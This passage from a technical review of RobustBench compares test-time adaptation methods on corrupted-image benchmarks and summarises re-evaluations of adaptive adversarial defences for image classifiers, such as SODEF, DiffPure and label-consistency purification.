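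There are other possible reasons to keep adapting models off these leaderboards. Their scores can depend on image order and batch size, neither of which affects a static model. RobustBench's sample code for ImageNet-3DCC tests one corruption type at one severity at a time, so an adapting model would receive a long run of images with the same kind of damage, which is the easiest situation for adaptation. Ranking adapting and static models together could therefore be misleading.

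If a model's predictions depend on other test images, that is a reason to specify the test stream or rank such models separately, but it has nothing to do with unreliable attacks. A rule based on this dependence would have no reason to exclude MEMO, which treats each image separately and resets afterwards, and it would exclude batch-dependent models even if they had no optimization loop.

### CARD-Deck

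The leading entry on both CIFAR corruption boards comes from *A Winning Hand* (2021), a paper that includes a batch-dependent method. In it, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some ways of removing most of a network's weights can improve its accuracy on corrupted images. They call the resulting small networks CARDs, for "compact, accurate, and robust deep neural networks", and combine two, four or six of them into a CARD-Deck. Half of a deck's networks are trained with AugMix and the other half with Gaussian noise.

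The paper describes two versions. The domain-agnostic version averages the predictions of all the networks. It processes each image separately and is an ordinary static model. The domain-adaptive version first selects the kind of training that suits the test images, then averages only the networks trained that way.

To decide, it measures how much of an image's variation lies at each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine grain. It takes the reciprocal of each measurement and scales the resulting list to length 1. Write s(X) for this list. For each kind of training, the software computes

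d = min_i ‖s(X_i) − (1/M) Σ_j s(Y_j)‖,

where the X_i are 5,000 training images altered in that way and the Y_j are M test images. It chooses the kind with the smaller d. Diffenderfer and colleagues used batches of M = 100, so a foggy picture in a batch of noisy ones could go to the networks that trained on noise. This version involves no gradient steps and no randomness during prediction. It satisfies the three rules but not the definition of a classifier as a function of one image.

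The paper's main results are for the adaptive version, but the scores on RobustBench look more like the agnostic version's. The table compares the RobustBench scores with the paper's results for six networks, each with 95% of its weights removed.

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic, in the paper | 96.6% | 92.7% | 80.1% | 71.1% |
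| Adaptive, in the paper | 96.8% | 92.75% | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| RobustBench | 96.56% | 92.78% | 79.93% | 71.08% |

Three of the four RobustBench scores are closer to the agnostic version. The exception is CIFAR-10-C, where the two versions are almost equal and rounding could explain the difference. The leader is therefore probably a static model, though the scores alone can't prove this.

The choice makes little difference to the ranking. On CIFAR-10-C, either version would be almost two points ahead of the next entry. In the table, choosing half of the six networks adds at most 0.2 points to corruption accuracy, although it roughly halves the prediction time. Diffenderfer and colleagues found a larger benefit, of one to two points on average, in decks of only two networks.

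### SODEF

SODEF is a borderline case of a defence with an "optimisation loop". Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. It adds a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) to a network. An ordinary layer transforms the image's features once, whereas a neural ODE changes them continuously according to a learned equation, which software solves in many small steps. Kang and colleagues designed the equation to have stable resting points, so that the features of a slightly altered image should end up near those of the original.

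The same stability can hide the gradient. In the simplest case, a feature z moves towards a resting point z* according to

dz/dt = −λ(z − z*).

After time T, a small initial change has been multiplied by e^(−λT). With λ = 2 and T = 5, that is about 0.00005, and the gradient shrinks by the same factor. A gradient-based attack then makes little progress, even if a larger change could push the features towards a different resting point. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022) suspect that this happens in their own stabilised neural ODE.

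SODEF is deterministic, treats each image separately and keeps its weights fixed. Its equation solver repeats a calculation many times but does not explicitly minimise a loss, so it can enter under a narrow reading of the loop rule. Croce, Gowal and colleagues take a broader view and class SODEF as an adaptive defence, arguing that layers of this kind define prediction as an optimisation process.

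RobustBench lists SODEF anyway, and Croce, one of the people behind the broader classification, seems to have added it. The *Releases* page credits the entry to the GitHub account that also hosts Croce's code for AutoAttack. The same release brought external evaluations into the ranking, so SODEF is ranked by its re-evaluated score of 64.20%, which puts it seventeenth in the README's CIFAR-10 L∞ table. Its AutoAttack score alone would put it fourth.

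### A preprocessor that adds noise

The defence in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) breaks the determinism rule more clearly. During both training and prediction, it adds random noise to each image and then smooths the image repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly six times the L∞ limit for an attacker.

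The best CIFAR-10 model from Stalder and colleagues, a WideResNet-82-12, scores 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% when the attack also uses EoT. They report that it ranks second on AutoAttack and third overall. These ranks agree with RobustBench's published scores but come from their own tests. The model was not on the leaderboard in July 2026, when Bunzel found no adversarial entry from later than 2024. The rules would not admit the model because it draws new noise for each prediction.

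The results also show why the rule is useful. All the figures in this table are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit:

| Network | Without the preprocessor | With it, AutoAttack | With it, AutoAttack and EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10, longer training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

For the smallest network, EoT reduces the apparent gain from 9.0 points to 4.1. The best model beats the leading static model's 73.71% under ordinary AutoAttack but falls below it once the attack accounts for the noise. The best model's gain is also less certain than the others, because the figure without the preprocessor comes from another group, which trained the network on three times as much synthetic data.

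Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter causes some gradient masking, so to get around it they designed an attack that leaves out the noise and computes gradients on the filtered image. The preprocessor still improved robustness under this attack, which suggests part of the gain is real. But the attack ran for at most ten iterations, compared with 100 for each run of APGD in AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could lower the scores further.

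## Adapted and static models on corrupted images

RobustBench's corruption leaderboards leave out most models that adapt at test time, but researchers have tested such models on the same kinds of corrupted images since 2020. Adaptation usually helps a lot when the corruption is heavy and is of the same kind throughout a batch. It helps less, and can do serious harm, when a batch mixes many kinds of corruption, when a few classes dominate the batch, or when updates build up over a long stream of images.

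### The 2020 experiments and the proposal for extra scores

Schneider and colleagues, whose method re-estimates batch normalisation statistics, argued that the usual ImageNet-C score is too pessimistic for many applications, such as a factory camera with a dirty lens, where the same flaw affects many pictures in a row. They proposed three versions of the test, which differ in the number of images, n, that the model may use together:

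- With n = 1, the model labels each image on its own, as in the usual test.
- With n = 8, the model can use eight images that share a corruption type and severity.
- With n = 50,000, the model can use every test image with that type and severity before it labels any of them.

The table gives their results as corruption accuracy on ImageNet-C. All the models are ResNet-50s except the last.

| Training | Static | 8 images | Full adaptation |
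|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 48.6% | 50.7% |
| Repainted photographs (SIN) | 45.2% | 51.6% | 53.1% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| ANT | 50.4% | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| ANT and SIN | 52.6% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| DeepAugment | 52.6% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Assemble Net, a combination of several techniques | 59.2% | Not tested | 60.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 65.2% | 68.2% | 70.3% |

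Only the ordinary ResNet-50 used all 50,000 images in the last column. The others used 4,096 at a time, which probably makes little difference, because most of the benefit came from the first 32 to 64 images. Eight images gave the ordinary ResNet-50 more than 9 points of its 11.5-point improvement. A single image lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, provided the training statistics kept most of the weight. A model that did not use its training statistics needed about eight images to beat its static score.

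Adaptation also changed the order of the models. AugMix ranked below ANT as a static model but above it after adaptation. Assemble Net was the best static ResNet-50, but both DeepAugment models overtook it after adaptation. A static ranking therefore does not reliably predict which model will do best after adapting.

The gain depends on the images in a batch having the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruption types and severities together, re-estimating the statistics lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Two ResNet-50s without batch normalisation did better on the shuffled images, with errors of 57.3% and 56.8%. On the usual sorted images, the adapted model did better than both, with an mCE of 62.2% against 72.4% and 72.0%.

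Adaptation gave mixed results on other kinds of change. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects, it lowered the error from 63.8% to 59.9%. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that ordinary models nearly always get wrong, the error stayed above 99%. Schneider and colleagues concluded that new statistics help when the features a model relies on are still present in the image but have shifted in scale, and not when the model learned the wrong features.

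They urged researchers to report the two adapted scores beside the ordinary one in all future work on ImageNet-C, but RobustBench's tables still give one corruption score per model. Later experiments have confirmed that adaptation helps on sorted images but also found failures that the two scores would miss. Both scores are measured on one corruption type and severity at a time, with nothing carried from one batch to the next, so neither would reveal a model that deteriorates over a long stream.

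### Why published numbers don't match the leaderboard

Adaptation papers often take their source model from RobustBench but report very different figures for it. The main reason is that RobustBench averages accuracy over all five levels of corruption severity, while many adaptation papers report the error rate at level 5 alone.

The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10-C board has a corruption accuracy of 73.46%. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this network at every severity, with and without adaptation. Their results reproduce the leaderboard's figure and show how much depends on the level chosen:

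| Severity | Static accuracy | Static error | Accuracy with Tent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 13.10% | 90.87% | 3.97 points |
| 2 | 81.34% | 18.66% | 89.12% | 7.78 points |
| 3 | 74.92% | 25.08% | 87.55% | 12.63 points |
| 4 | 67.64% | 32.36% | 84.79% | 17.15 points |
| 5 | 56.49% | 43.51% | 81.42% | 24.93 points |
| Average | 73.46% | 26.54% | 86.75% | 13.29 points |

The same network can therefore have an error of 43.5% in an adaptation paper and an accuracy of 73.46% on RobustBench. The choice of severity also affects how useful adaptation looks, since Tent's gain at level 5 is almost twice its average gain.

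The same problem arises on ImageNet-C. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a corruption accuracy of 39.48% on RobustBench but 18.0% in *RDumb*, which uses the highest severity. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses severity level 3. For the WideResNet-28-10, accuracy at level 3 is close to the average over all levels, so the paper's figures are easier to compare with the leaderboard's.

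Tests that use the same corruption severity can still differ in when they reset the model. Guha Majumdar and Saha sent images in batches of 200 and started with a fresh copy of the model for each corruption type and severity. A continual test keeps adapting the same copy throughout, so the model can score differently on identical images.

### Whether adaptation would change the rankings

With Tent, the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 averages 86.75% accuracy, which would move it from last place to eleventh among the 17 models in the CIFAR-10-C table by Croce and colleagues. This is a large improvement for a network with no special training, but it is still 6 points behind the leader. Re-estimating the statistics alone would put the network twelfth, with 85.63%. The comparison leaves the other 16 models static, although adaptation might improve some of them too.

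On ImageNet-C, an adapted model from 2020 scores higher than RobustBench's leader. The ResNeXt-101 in Schneider and colleagues' table reached 70.3%, compared with 67.55% for DeiT Base. Several things differ between the two results:

- The ResNeXt-101 is a convolutional network with batch normalisation, and DeiT Base is a transformer.
- The ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, while DeiT Base comes from a 2022 paper with its own training method.
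- The ResNeXt-101 adapted to 4,096 images with the same damage, while DeiT Base labelled each image separately.
- Schneider and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, and RobustBench uses a sample of 5,000.

The choice of test photographs probably matters least. Two static models appear in both sets of results, and each model's score differs by only about 0.3 points between the sets. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.2% in one and 39.48% in the other, and the DeepAugment model scores 52.6% and 52.90%.

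Most of the ResNeXt-101's strength comes from the network and its training. As a static model it scores 65.2%, which would already put it second in the README's table. Adapting with only eight images would move it to first. However, static models that RobustBench doesn't list have reached about 78%, so this result does not show that adapted models beat the best static ones.

### Where adaptation helps and where it harms

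Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C averaged 13.29 points but varied widely by type of corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha found average gains of 27.95 points for noise, 15.42 for blur, 8.37 for digital damage and 5.10 for weather. In the hardest case, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 66.96%. Most of this improvement came from the new statistics, which raised accuracy to 63.73% without any gradient step.

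Tent reduced accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and re-estimated statistics reduced it in 7. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, on which the static model was already about 90% accurate or better. The losses were small. At the lowest level of brightness change, accuracy fell by 1.14 points with Tent and by 0.79 points with re-estimated statistics.

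A likely explanation is that statistics from 200 images are less precise than those from the whole training set. Correcting the shift outweighs this loss of precision on heavily damaged images, but not on nearly clean ones, where there is little to correct. Schneider and colleagues saw a similar pattern on clean ImageNet photographs, where the adapted model approached the static model's accuracy only as the batches grew.

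Small losses could still matter for a camera that mostly takes good pictures. Suppose adaptation lowers accuracy by 1.14 points on lightly altered images and raises it by 24.93 points on severely damaged ones, and that the two kinds arrive in separate batches. Adaptation then raises overall accuracy only if more than about 4% of the images are severely damaged. RobustBench's average gives every severity equal weight, so it would overstate the benefit of adaptation for this camera.

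A system might avoid these losses by adapting only when the images have changed enough. Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between training and test statistics rises with a model's error. Within one known type of corruption, accuracy predictions based on this distance were off by one or two percentage points, but for an unfamiliar corruption in the same family they were off by 5 to 15 points. Measuring the distance requires no labels, but neither study tested using it to decide when to adapt.

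The 2026 study is less informative about EATA, the version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images. EATA gained only 0.08 points more than re-estimated statistics, and Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filtering blocks most of the useful updates. The threshold of one filter probably explains this. Their version skips an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the running average is above 0.05. If that average is spread evenly over C classes, the similarity is at least 1/√C, which is about 0.03 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but 0.32 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A threshold of 0.05 can therefore work on ImageNet but reject almost every image on CIFAR-10.

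Batch size made a modest difference in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests on six corruption types. With re-estimated statistics, accuracy rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 to 83.62% with batches of 512. Tent's accuracy was highest with batches of 128, at 85.06%, and fell to 84.77% with batches of 512. The drop may occur because larger batches give better statistics but Tent makes fewer updates for the same number of images. They did not test this explanation by varying the number of updates separately.

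### Adapting adversarially trained models

Wu and colleagues found that adaptation can recover part of the clean accuracy that models lose through adversarial training. They downloaded eight adversarially trained models from RobustBench and adapted them to clean CIFAR images. The table shows the average clean accuracy.

| Models | Static | Re-estimated statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four CIFAR-10 models | 86.8% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
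| Four CIFAR-100 models | 64.4% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

Tent improved all eight models, by 0.9 to 8.0 points. One WideResNet-28 rose from 88.25% to 92.81% with Tent, and to 93.07% with a related method that trains the model on its own predicted probabilities. The ordinary WideResNet-28 scores 94.78%, so adaptation closed about three quarters of the gap.

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on batch normalisation. During adversarial training, the network sees attacked images, whose statistics differ from those of clean images. That can't be the whole explanation, because replacing the statistics reduced accuracy in seven of the eight models. The improvement came from Tent's changes to the learned scales and shifts. Those changes may also undo some of the model's learned resistance to attacks, so a gain in clean accuracy does not show that the adapted model is as robust as before.

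On corrupted images, the benefit of starting from a robust (adversarially trained) model depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, one adapted robust model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the adapted ordinary model. On CIFAR-100-C, the adapted robust models were less accurate than the adapted ordinary model, but more accurate than the ordinary model without adaptation.

On ImageNet-C, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s were about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 when static. After adaptation, they were roughly equal to it, and at severity 5 they were about 10 points ahead. Adversarial training's poor results on RobustBench's ImageNet-C board may therefore not hold for adapted models. Wu and colleagues did not try to train the best possible robust source model for adaptation, and the models they compared had different training settings.

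### Sensitivity to settings, source models and class order

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that compares about ten methods under the same conditions. Its purpose was to test how much of the methods' reported success depended on favourable settings, a suitable source model or an easy test stream.

Tent's accuracy depended heavily on its settings. Zhao and colleagues ran it on noisy CIFAR-10 images with five learning rates and one to five gradient steps per batch, and accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%. At a learning rate of 0.005, one step gave 73.3% and five steps gave 33.7%. A user without labels could not directly tell which of these results they had got.

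The problem remained even when Zhao and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the best number of steps for each batch. With SHOT, another adaptation method, accuracy improved on the first few batches and then dropped quickly. The best model for one batch had adapted too closely to it and was a poor starting point for later ones. They found the same problem with Tent.

The training of the source model also matters. AugMix and a similar method, PixMix, made static models more accurate on corrupted images but reduced the gain from adaptation. Even so, fully trained models that used them had the highest accuracy after adaptation. The 2020 results only partly agree. Adaptation helped the model trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix less than it helped the ordinary ResNet-50, but it helped the model trained with AugMix alone almost as much as the ordinary one.

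The order of the images caused the largest failures. In one test, CIFAR-10-C images of the same class tended to arrive close together. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Method | Classes mixed | Similar classes together |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 27.5% | 79.9% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 79.6% |
| CoTTA, online | 42.5% | 82.6% |
| Test-time training, reset after each update | 20.9% | 27.8% |
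| MEMO | 38.1% | 12.7% |

Re-estimated statistics and Tent were among the better methods when classes were mixed, but they did far worse than not adapting when similar classes arrived together. They also failed on clean CIFAR-10 images with very uneven classes, where the error was 7.8% for the static model, 77.8% for re-estimated statistics and 76.3% for Tent.

MEMO's figures need more caution. It is supposed to treat each image separately, so the order of the images should not affect it, yet its error fell by about 25 points when similar classes arrived together. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues used correct labels to choose the number of steps, which gives an unusual advantage when a batch contains mostly one class. Tent had the same help with its settings and still failed, which makes its failures more convincing.

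Adaptation could also increase error on new, uncorrupted photographs, and no method was best on every dataset. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, the static model had an error of 12.8%. Re-estimating the statistics raised this to 19.0%, and Tent raised it to 17.9%.

### Long streams and periodic resets

*RDumb* tested whether adaptation keeps working over very long periods. The usual continual test for ImageNet has 750,000 images, too few to reveal some failures. Its corruption types also differ greatly in difficulty, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy falls because the model has become worse or because the images are harder.

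The paper introduced a longer benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image receives two types of corruption. The software gradually weakens one and strengthens the other, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. It chooses the strengths to keep a static ResNet-50's accuracy close to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%.

Each run has 7.5 million images made from the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times with different crops and corruptions. The full benchmark has 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulty levels, three speeds of change and three orderings of the corruptions.

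The paper's resetting method uses EATA's updates without the penalty against forgetting, and restores the source model after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table compares accuracy for a ResNet-50:

| Method | Usual continual test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
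| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| EATA without its penalty, with resets | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA beat the static model in the usual test but fell below it in all three long tests, although its designers built it for changing conditions. EATA without its penalty did even better in the usual test, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on the medium CCC runs. Adding resets to the same updates raised this to 38.9%. On the hard runs, EATA and the resetting method differ by no more than the variation between runs, so these results show only that resets do about as well.

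Resets work because the model adapts quickly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, EATA without its penalty reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, roughly a fifth of the interval between resets. Accuracy then declined more slowly than it had risen. Changing the interval made little difference. Accuracy on the tuning images was 46.0% with resets every 500 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000.

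In their August 2026 study, Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent for 256 batches through six repeating corruptions and found no collapse. Tent's accuracy was 76.37% when Gaussian noise returned, up from 74.37% the first time. A CCC run has about 117,000 batches, so stability over 256 is weak evidence about a system that runs for months.

### Larger and newer models

Adaptation tends to add less to models that already handle corruption well. Schneider and colleagues compared ResNeXt-101 networks with and without pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Re-estimating the statistics lowered the mCE of one version from 66.6% to 56.7% without this pre-training, but only from 51.7% to 51.6% with it. The mCE of a larger pre-trained network rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

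Their experiments covered only re-estimated statistics. *RDumb* also tested gradient updates on three transformers, which gained less than the ResNet-50 but still improved on the medium CCC runs when the software reset them regularly:

| Network | Medium, static | Medium, EATA | Medium, resets | Hard, static | Hard, EATA | Hard, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 35.4% | 38.9% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
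| ViT-B/16 | 42.0% | 38.5% | 50.2% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| MaxViT | 45.1% | 47.1% | 49.9% | 22.0% | 15.4% | 22.0% |
| SwinV2 | 33.2% | 35.6% | 36.5% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.0% |

EATA was the only earlier gradient-based method that stayed more accurate than the static ResNet-50 at all three difficulty levels, but it lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 on the medium runs and of all three transformers on the hard ones. On the shorter continual test, EATA had instead raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%. Resets prevented the large losses, but on the hard runs they barely helped two of the transformers and slightly lowered SwinV2's accuracy.

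Vision-language models can suffer similar losses, as BCA's effect on CLIP showed, so a method that works on a ResNet-50 needs to be tested again on newer models. Much research still uses ResNet-50. *RDumb++*, a January 2026 paper on deciding when to reset, updates only that network's batch normalisation scales and shifts. The same updates would probably add less to the transformers at the top of RobustBench's ImageNet-C leaderboard than they do to a ResNet-50.

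## Defences that adapt to each input, tested under attack

An adaptive defence optimises the image, the activations or the model at prediction time to resist attacks. The most thorough test of such defences is the 2022 study by Croce, Gowal and colleagues from the University of Tübingen, DeepMind and Everyday Robots. They attacked nine defences and found that all nine were less robust than their papers had reported. Five of the nine were built on an adversarially trained model, and none of those five made the underlying model more robust.

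### The nine defences

Croce, Gowal and colleagues chose nine defences, published between 2020 and 2022, that together covered the main ways of adapting. They left out older defences that other researchers had already analysed and any that appeared during the study. Seven change the image and two change the model's internal features. Three of the nine involve randomness.

The attacker in the study knows the whole defence, including any extra networks, but not the random numbers it will draw. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit of 8/255. The last column compares the time for one prediction with that of the static model alone.

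| Defence | What it does to each input | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (2021) | Moves features towards stable resting points | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control (2021) | Corrects activations that look unusual | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD (2021) | Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
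| Anti-adversary (2022) | Changes the image to make the model more confident | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Label consistency (2020) | Changes the image until altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ (2021) | Takes one step towards what a second network considers clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier (2021) | Takes several such steps | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
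| Natural supervision (2021) | Changes the image to fit patterns common in natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP (2021) | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The figures for closed-loop control were measured with a much smaller limit, 2/255. The "reported" figure is from the study's own reproduction of the original test, because the closed-loop control paper's claim of about 50% depended on settings that the paper did not fully document.

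Four defences kept less than half of their reported accuracy. ADP still gained 33.7 points over its static model, but that model was an ordinary classifier with no robustness. Adversarially trained models of moderate size already scored well above 50%, and they needed only one run of the network per prediction.

### SODEF and the unaltered images

Kang and colleagues had tested SODEF with a transfer attack, which alters images to fool one model and then tries them on another. They ran AutoAttack on the underlying static model, a network adversarially trained with the TRADES method, and gave the resulting images to SODEF. In the 2022 study, SODEF had 60.9% accuracy on this test, compared with 53.9% for the static model.

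The result was misleading because AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't find a change that fools the static model. The static model withstood the attack on 539 of 1,000 test images, so SODEF received those 539 unperturbed. AutoAttack also stops working on an image as soon as the static model gets it wrong. Many of the images that fooled the static model were therefore probably only just past the boundary between two classes, where a small shift in the features could undo the attack. SODEF classified 609 images correctly, which means at least 70 of them had fooled the static model.

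Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead ran APGD on every image for 100 iterations and kept the version with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled the static model. They did this with three losses and counted SODEF as wrong on an image if any of the three versions fooled it. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, with 17 fewer images classified correctly than by the static model. Under the L2 limit, SODEF's accuracy was 66.8% against the original transfer attack and 58.2% against the stronger one, compared with 59.1% for the static model.

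The same method accounts for most of the drop in SODEF's score on RobustBench, where the entry uses a larger network. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim, later confirmed the result for the smaller network. Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through SODEF's equation solver, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 49.28%.

### A defence that could not change any label

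The anti-adversary defence makes two small changes to the image, each of which raises the static model's confidence in the label it first predicted. The changes are meant to cancel an attack designed to lower that confidence.

But raising a model's confidence in its own answer does not change the answer. Apart from rare numerical errors, the defended model gives every image the same label as the static model, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the other. Their robust accuracies must therefore be equal, and the reported 79.2% could only come from attacks that failed to find perturbations that work.

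The attacks failed because the defence makes the model highly confident almost everywhere, which masks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack is also less effective, because it relies on small differences between the model's scores.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image. It left both models with 66.6% accuracy. Transferring APGD images from the static model left both with 63.7%. The defence's own paper had acknowledged that a transfer attack would get around it. The paper also reported attacks that use only labels, but these left both models with 86.0%, compared with a clean accuracy of 88.0%. Such a small drop suggests that the attacks were set up wrongly or stopped too early.

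### A purifier that fell from 51.02% to 3.7%

The label-consistency defence comes from *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2020) by Shi, Holtz and Mishne. It makes two altered copies of an image, a₁(x) and a₂(x), and measures how much the model's outputs for them differ:

A(x) = ‖f(a₁(x)) − f(a₂(x))‖₂.

The defence takes five gradient steps on the image to reduce this difference. It repeats the process with eleven limits on how much the image may change and keeps the result with the lowest A. This takes 110 forward and backward runs of the network before the final prediction.

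The reported 51.02% came from a transfer attack that takes a single gradient step. In the original tests, this attack was often stronger than PGD, which takes many steps and should do at least as well. Croce, Gowal and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the gradients are misleading.

Their own attack targeted the whole purification process. It computed a gradient at each intermediate image the defence produced, then moved the original image in the average direction of those gradients. After 1,000 iterations, the defence's accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for its static model. The defence therefore made a few images harder to attack, but it required 518 times as much computation as the static model.

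### BPDA and EoT in practice

Against a purifier P, an attacker using BPDA usually takes the gradient at the purified image x′ = P(x) and applies it directly to x:

∇ₓ L(P(x)) ≈ ∇L(x′).

Croce, Gowal and colleagues adapted this idea to each defence. In one variation, they averaged over the intermediate images. Against closed-loop control, whose developers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, they treated the corrections to the activations as constants and differentiated only through the final prediction. This rough approximation lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with PGD and to 5.6% with APGD. Against HD, which normally takes 20 steps, they computed the attack on a 5-step version and tested the resulting images on the full defence.

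For EoT, the study averaged gradients over 4 runs for HD, 16 for natural supervision and 200 for ADP. The ADP paper had measured 69.71% robust accuracy using BPDA with EoT. BPDA approximates the gradient, but an attacker can compute ADP's true gradient because its purifier consists only of ordinary network runs. Ten steps of APGD with the true gradient reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%.

Researchers can also fix a defence's random draws to measure how much of its accuracy depends on them. Doing so lowered natural supervision's accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%. Randomness therefore accounted for about two points, and the optimisation itself had not made the static model any more robust.

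### Recommendations for testing adaptive defences

In place of a standard test, Croce, Gowal and colleagues recommend that researchers do the following:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and consider other source models, such as those in RobustBench's Model Zoo. Include perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label, and never substitute the clean image.
2. Check with several black-box attacks, such as Square Attack and RayS, that the defence is more robust than its static model.
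3. Attack the full defence with strong gradient-based methods wherever possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most cases.
4. If the gradients fail, combine APGD with BPDA and try more than one approximation.
5. If the defence is random, use EoT or fix the random draws at each attack step.
6. Always design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than the standard ones.

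AID-purifier shows why a transfer attack alone is not enough. It scored 56.0% on adversarial images transferred from its static model, higher than the static model's 49.3%, but a direct attack with BPDA lowered its score to 43.8%.

Some later work has followed this advice. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) starts from several adversarially trained models and counts an image as a failure if any attack in a group succeeds on it. The group includes transfer attacks aimed at the defence's main weakness, its reliance on the static model's predicted labels.

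### Limits of the study

The study tested most of the defences on 1,000 images, so one percentage point is ten images. Natural supervision scored one point below its static model. HD lowered the accuracy of one static model by two points but left two others almost unchanged, at 59.2% against 59.2% and 45.2% against 45.0%. The evidence that these defences don't improve their models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they weaken them. The evidence of harm is stronger for AID-purifier, which lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100.

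Croce, Gowal and colleagues did not always test the exact original defence. They wrote their own version of HD because its code was not available. For closed-loop control, they had to train a network and search for settings that worked. Natural supervision compares each image with others in its batch, and they reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defence.

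The one apparent success was AID-purifier on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, and a longer attack reduced that only to 25.0%. But the static model was unusually weak, since standard adversarial training can give more than 40% on the same data.

The authors called their results disappointing but still considered adaptive defences promising. The failure of nine defences can't rule out one with a different design. The authors hoped that the extra computation might become an advantage if each second it added to the defender's work added much more to the attacker's. They also asked researchers to report how much computation a defence needs alongside its gains in robustness.

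### DiffPure's claim and its re-evaluation

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* made the strongest new claim in 2022. Its purifier, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. With an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier, DiffPure scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best static model of that size trained without extra data. On ImageNet, it scored 40.93% with a ResNet-50, about three points more than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

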